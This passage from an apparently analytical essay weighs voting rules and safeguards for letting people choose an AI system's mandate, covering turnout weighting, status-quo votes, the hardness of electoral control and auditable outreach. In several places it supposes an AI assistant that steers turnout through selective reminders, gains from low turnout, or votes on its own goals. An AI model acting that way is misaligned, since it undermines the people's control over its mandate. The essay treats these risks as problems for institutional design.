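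Simulations tested the idea with 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row. Under most of the voting rules tested, absences left some voters on the losing side for longer. With the artificial delegates, results stayed close to those of full participation until people missed more than half the votes.

The test favored the delegates because the simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates used to predict them. Members of the majority and the minority were also equally likely to be absent, so the simulations did not test a turnout gap between the two sides. A delegate cannot learn to predict someone who never votes. And if the AI system whose mandate is at stake also ran the delegates, it would be voting on its own goals.

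### The objection from equal votes

Many people would object that reweighting gives some voters more say than others. At the turnout rates that Hamel and colleagues report for American midterms, a vote from someone under 30 would count about 1.75 times as much as one from a group with average turnout. Older people who took the trouble to vote could reasonably ask why their votes should count for less.

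Unequal votes also have a bad history. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) mentions a system introduced in Sweden in 1866 that gave the wealthiest members of some rural communities as many as 5,000 votes each. In a tenth of the districts, three voters could decide the result.

Defenders of weighting can reply that equal influence sometimes requires unequal weights. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) describes how Lionel Penrose worked this out in 1946 for a successor to the League of Nations. If n people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is about √(2 ÷ (πn)). In a country with four times as many voters, that chance is half as big. The larger country should therefore have about twice the voting power, not four times as much, to give all citizens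 equal influence.

Penrose's weights make up for the size of a person's country, which the person cannot choose. Turnout weights also give extra influence to groups whose members could have voted but chose not to. This is a strong objection to using them in a binding election, but a much weaker one if a developer uses the vote only as evidence of what people want.

### Requiring or paying people to vote

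If nearly everyone votes, there are few people left to mobilize. Non-voters can reverse a result only if they outnumber the winner's lead. In the two-bloc example, 49,000 people stay home, enough to reverse almost any result. At 91% turnout, the average in Australian states with compulsory voting, only 9,000 would stay home. They could reverse a lead of at most about 10% of the vote, and only if they all voted the same way.

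Fines for not voting would still leave some people out, including anyone who prefers to pay the fine, hands in a blank ballot or is not on the register. Fines are also harder on poor people. Paying people to vote avoids that problem and should appeal most to those with little money, who tend to vote less. But payment does little for someone who is ill or has no free time, and in Brazil offering raffle tickets raised turnout less than plain information did.

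An AI company could require all its users to vote before they continue using its assistant, with "no preference" as one of the options. Selective reminders would then no longer affect which active users vote. The vote would still leave out people who had quit because they disliked the assistant, as well as people who never used it but feel its effects. Some users would click anything to get back to their work. The assistant could still try to persuade people to vote differently.

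### Counting absentees as votes for the status quo

Another approach keeps all votes equal but makes change harder when turnout is low. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020, also known as *Safe Voting*) proposes a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo. The rule also guards against fake or duplicate voters, known as "sybils".

They want the rule to have two properties. *Safety*, in its strictest form, means that a proposal passes only if most genuine voters want it, including those who stayed home. *Liveness* means that the genuine voters who take part can change the status quo if they all agree. Let μ be the share of the voter roll that is genuine but absent, σ the share that is fake, and τ the number of imaginary votes for each vote cast. Then the rule is

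safe if τ ≥ (1 + σ) ÷ (1 − μ) − 1

live if τ < 2(1 − σ − μ) ÷ (1 − μ) − 1

A value of τ can meet both conditions only if 3σ + 2μ is less than 1. A roll with 10% fake voters and 30% absentees qualifies. The paper's own example, with 20% of each, gives exactly 1, and no rule can work at that limit, according to its proof.

Without fake voters, the safety condition in effect counts everyone who stays home as a vote against the proposal. If 70 of 100 people vote, τ must be at least 0.43, which adds 30 imaginary votes against the proposal, one for each absentee. The proposal then needs more than 50 of the 70 real votes.

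One-sided mobilization therefore cannot pass a proposal that most people oppose. Unlike under Italy's quorum, opponents gain nothing from a boycott, because staying home has the same effect as voting No. Mobilization can still decide whether a popular proposal passes, because each supporter who turns up adds a Yes vote and removes the No vote that their absence would have counted as, which moves the margin by two.

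The drawback is a strong bias toward the status quo. If only 51 of 100 people vote, all 51 must agree for anything to change. At 50% turnout or below, no rule can be both safe and live. Suppose 40 people vote and all want a change. A live rule must accept it, but the 60 absentees may all oppose it, and the ballots would be the same either way. Turnout can be far lower than that. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of eligible voters took part.

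Organizers can accept less safety to make change possible. With 40% turnout and τ = 0.5, a proposal needs more than 75% of the votes cast, so it could pass with the support of just over 30% of eligible people. If absence is random and there are no fake voters, a large electorate needs no imaginary votes, because absentees want the same things as participants. Organizers cannot assume that absence is random when someone may be influencing who votes.

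The rule also needs a status quo, which doesn't exist when people choose the first mandate for a new AI system, so whoever picks the default gains influence. Later, an assistant that expects to score well under its current mandate would gain from low turnout, as it would under a quorum.

### Choosing a rule that is hard to control

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began the study of which voting rules are hard to control. In their model, an attacker knows every voter's preferences and can add or delete a limited number of voters to make a chosen candidate win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to approval voting and to attackers who only want to stop a candidate from winning outright.

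| Rule | Who wins | Planning a candidate's victory | Planning a candidate's defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first choices | Easy | Easy |
| Approval | The candidate whom the most voters approve of | Hard | Easy |
| Condorcet | The candidate who beats each rival one-on-one | Hard | Easy |

"Easy" means an algorithm always finds the answer in time that grows only moderately with the size of the election. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows of such an algorithm and most researchers doubt one exists.

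Under plurality, the attacker can simply add people whose first choice is the favored candidate. Under the Condorcet rule, a new voter may prefer that candidate to one rival but not to another, so the attacker has to find a combination of voters that makes the candidate beat every rival head-to-head. With only two options, both rules become ordinary majority voting and the attack is easy to plan, so computational hardness does not protect a yes-or-no vote on a mandate.

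Even with many options, the protection is weak. A hard problem has some very difficult cases, but a particular election may not be one of them. In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2012) tested this on simulated elections with 4 to 128 voters. Bucklin voting, one of their rules, counts first choices, then first and second choices, and so on until a candidate has a majority. Their program could delete up to a third of the voters. For some election sizes, it found a way to make the chosen candidate win in every election with purely random votes, and in up to 42% of elections with two main currents of opinion. It often ran out of time with more than 32 voters, but the limit was only ten minutes on a desktop computer.

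Real opinions may make an attack even easier to plan. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) proved in *The Shield that Never Was* that many of the hard problems become easy if everyone's preferences follow a single scale, such as from low to high taxes. An attacker also doesn't need to find the smallest possible set of voters. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that an efficient algorithm can find a reasonably small set under approval voting, but not under the Condorcet rule.

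*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) applies the theory to parliaments, where adding or deleting a voter means persuading a member to vote or abstain. Some of these control problems become practical to solve when only a few options come before the favored one on the agenda. Fixed voting weights don't protect a decision much either, since under plurality with a set number of candidates, an attacker can add the supporters with the heaviest votes.

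### Testing how easily a result could change

An attacker's calculation can also help organizers judge how fragile a result is. For an ordinary two-option vote, the smallest change in one group's turnout that would erase the winner's lead is

smallest shift = lead ÷ (n × |2s − 1|)

Here n is the size of the group and s is the share of its voters who support X. In the two-bloc example, X would tie instead of losing if turnout in the first bloc rose by 400 ÷ (50,000 × 0.4), or 2 percentage points. A one-point rise in the first bloc combined with a one-point fall in the second would also produce a tie.

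Organizers can compare this figure with the effects researchers have measured. The table assumes that everyone in the first bloc gets a message and nobody in the second does.

| Message | Effect on turnout (points) | Largest lead it could erase |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2010 message with friends' faces | 0.39 | 78 votes |
| Emails and texts in Brazil's online vote | 4.7 | 940 votes |
| "Neighbors" letter in Michigan | 8 | 1,600 votes |

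Facebook's message would not overturn the 400-vote result, but the other two would. If the sender can pick out individual supporters, organizers should replace 2s − 1 with 1. Then 400 extra voters, a rise of 0.8 points in the first bloc's turnout, would be enough to erase the lead.

A developer could promise to act on a result only if no plausible change in who took part would reverse it. Mary Laffoy, who chaired Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, used similar reasoning when she set aside four close votes because seven improperly recruited members had taken part.

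The developer has to decide before the vote what counts as plausible. Otherwise, it could adjust the test to reject results it dislikes. It also has to decide what happens when a result fails the test. Keeping the current mandate brings back the bias toward the status quo and gives anyone who likes that mandate a reason to keep the vote close. Holding a second vote without the assistant's reminders would be fairer but would cost more and might be just as close.

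Organizers can run a similar test on votes with more than two options. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that an algorithm can quickly find the smallest set of voters whose arrival or absence would deny the winner an outright victory under plurality, approval voting or the Condorcet rule. Organizers need only the ballots to test what would have happened if some voters had stayed away, but they would have to estimate what absentees want to test the effect of more people coming.

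### Outreach that outsiders can check

Organizers can also limit what an assistant that sends reminders can do. The simplest measure is to have it send everyone the same message at the same time. The schedule has to be compulsory, because otherwise the assistant can still choose whether to send a reminder at all. This prevents deliberate favoritism, though a general reminder can still happen to help one side.

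A public log of who was due to receive which message would make secret favoritism harder. To protect privacy, it could report only totals for each group. A log works well for a standard reminder but much less so for a chatbot, which might encourage one user to vote and only answer another's question. Outsiders would have to read private conversations to notice the difference.

A log also cannot show how the messages affected turnout. To measure that, organizers can withhold them from a randomly chosen *holdout group*, as Facebook did in 2010, and let outsiders compare turnout. The holdout has to be large. In the two-bloc example, withholding reminders from 10% of each bloc would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between the blocs only if that difference were at least about 3 points, but 2 points is enough to erase X's 400-vote deficit. Withholding reminders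 from half of each bloc would lower the detectable difference to about 1.8 points, but half the electorate would get no reminder.

The holdout group's votes can also be used to estimate the result without any reminders, which a counterfactual mandate requires. With a 10% holdout, about 5,100 people in that group would vote, and the margin of error on the estimated lead would be nearly three percentage points. X's actual deficit was 0.8 points, so the estimate could not settle such a close vote. People who receive reminders may also talk to friends in the holdout group, which would hide part of the reminders' effect. Organizers can reduce this problem by assigning whole households or towns at random.

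Outside researchers have recently gained a legal route to some of the data they would need. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced rules that let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. According to the adopted text, platforms had previously shared such data voluntarily. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and cover data on recommendations and algorithms (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, said the regulators would then begin assessing the first applications. Regulators can also demand data themselves (van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, 2025).

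Election interference is one of the subjects researchers may study, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hinder them. Researchers can get only the data they need to study "systemic risks" and platforms' efforts to reduce them, according to the Croatian regulator's page *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. They must first consider whether public data would be enough, as the Irish regulator explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

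This kind of access could help settle a dispute in the EU like the one over Google's 2020 reminders, but it would probably come too late to affect the vote. Researchers also cannot create a holdout group afterwards, so they might learn from the records who saw a reminder but not how many people voted because of it. The rules would cover an AI assistant only if it belonged to a service that the law treats as a very large platform or search engine.

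### Keeping outreach separate from the AI system

A developer could instead have an independent body send the reminders or recruit the assembly. The assistant would have no influence over who gets a message, so it could no longer affect its mandate through decisions about reminders. During the voting period, it could answer questions about the vote only with a link to an official page.

This would leave users with less help, and those who find the process confusing would lose the most. The independent body may also have interests of its own or make mistakes, as Red C's recruiter did in Ireland. If the developer pays that body and supplies its contact list, the body may have little real independence. The assistant would also keep talking to people about other things, and those who enjoy using it may be more likely to open a message about its future.

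Even when outreach is separate, a developer can still accidentally select for assistants that influence the vote. In the earlier example, one version of an assistant averaged 9.2 points because its reminders helped X win, while another averaged 7.2. The developer can avoid rewarding that difference by comparing the versions separately under each mandate, since both score 10 under X and 6 under Y. This requires enough communities with each mandate, and communities that choose X may differ from those that choose Y in ways that also affect the scores.
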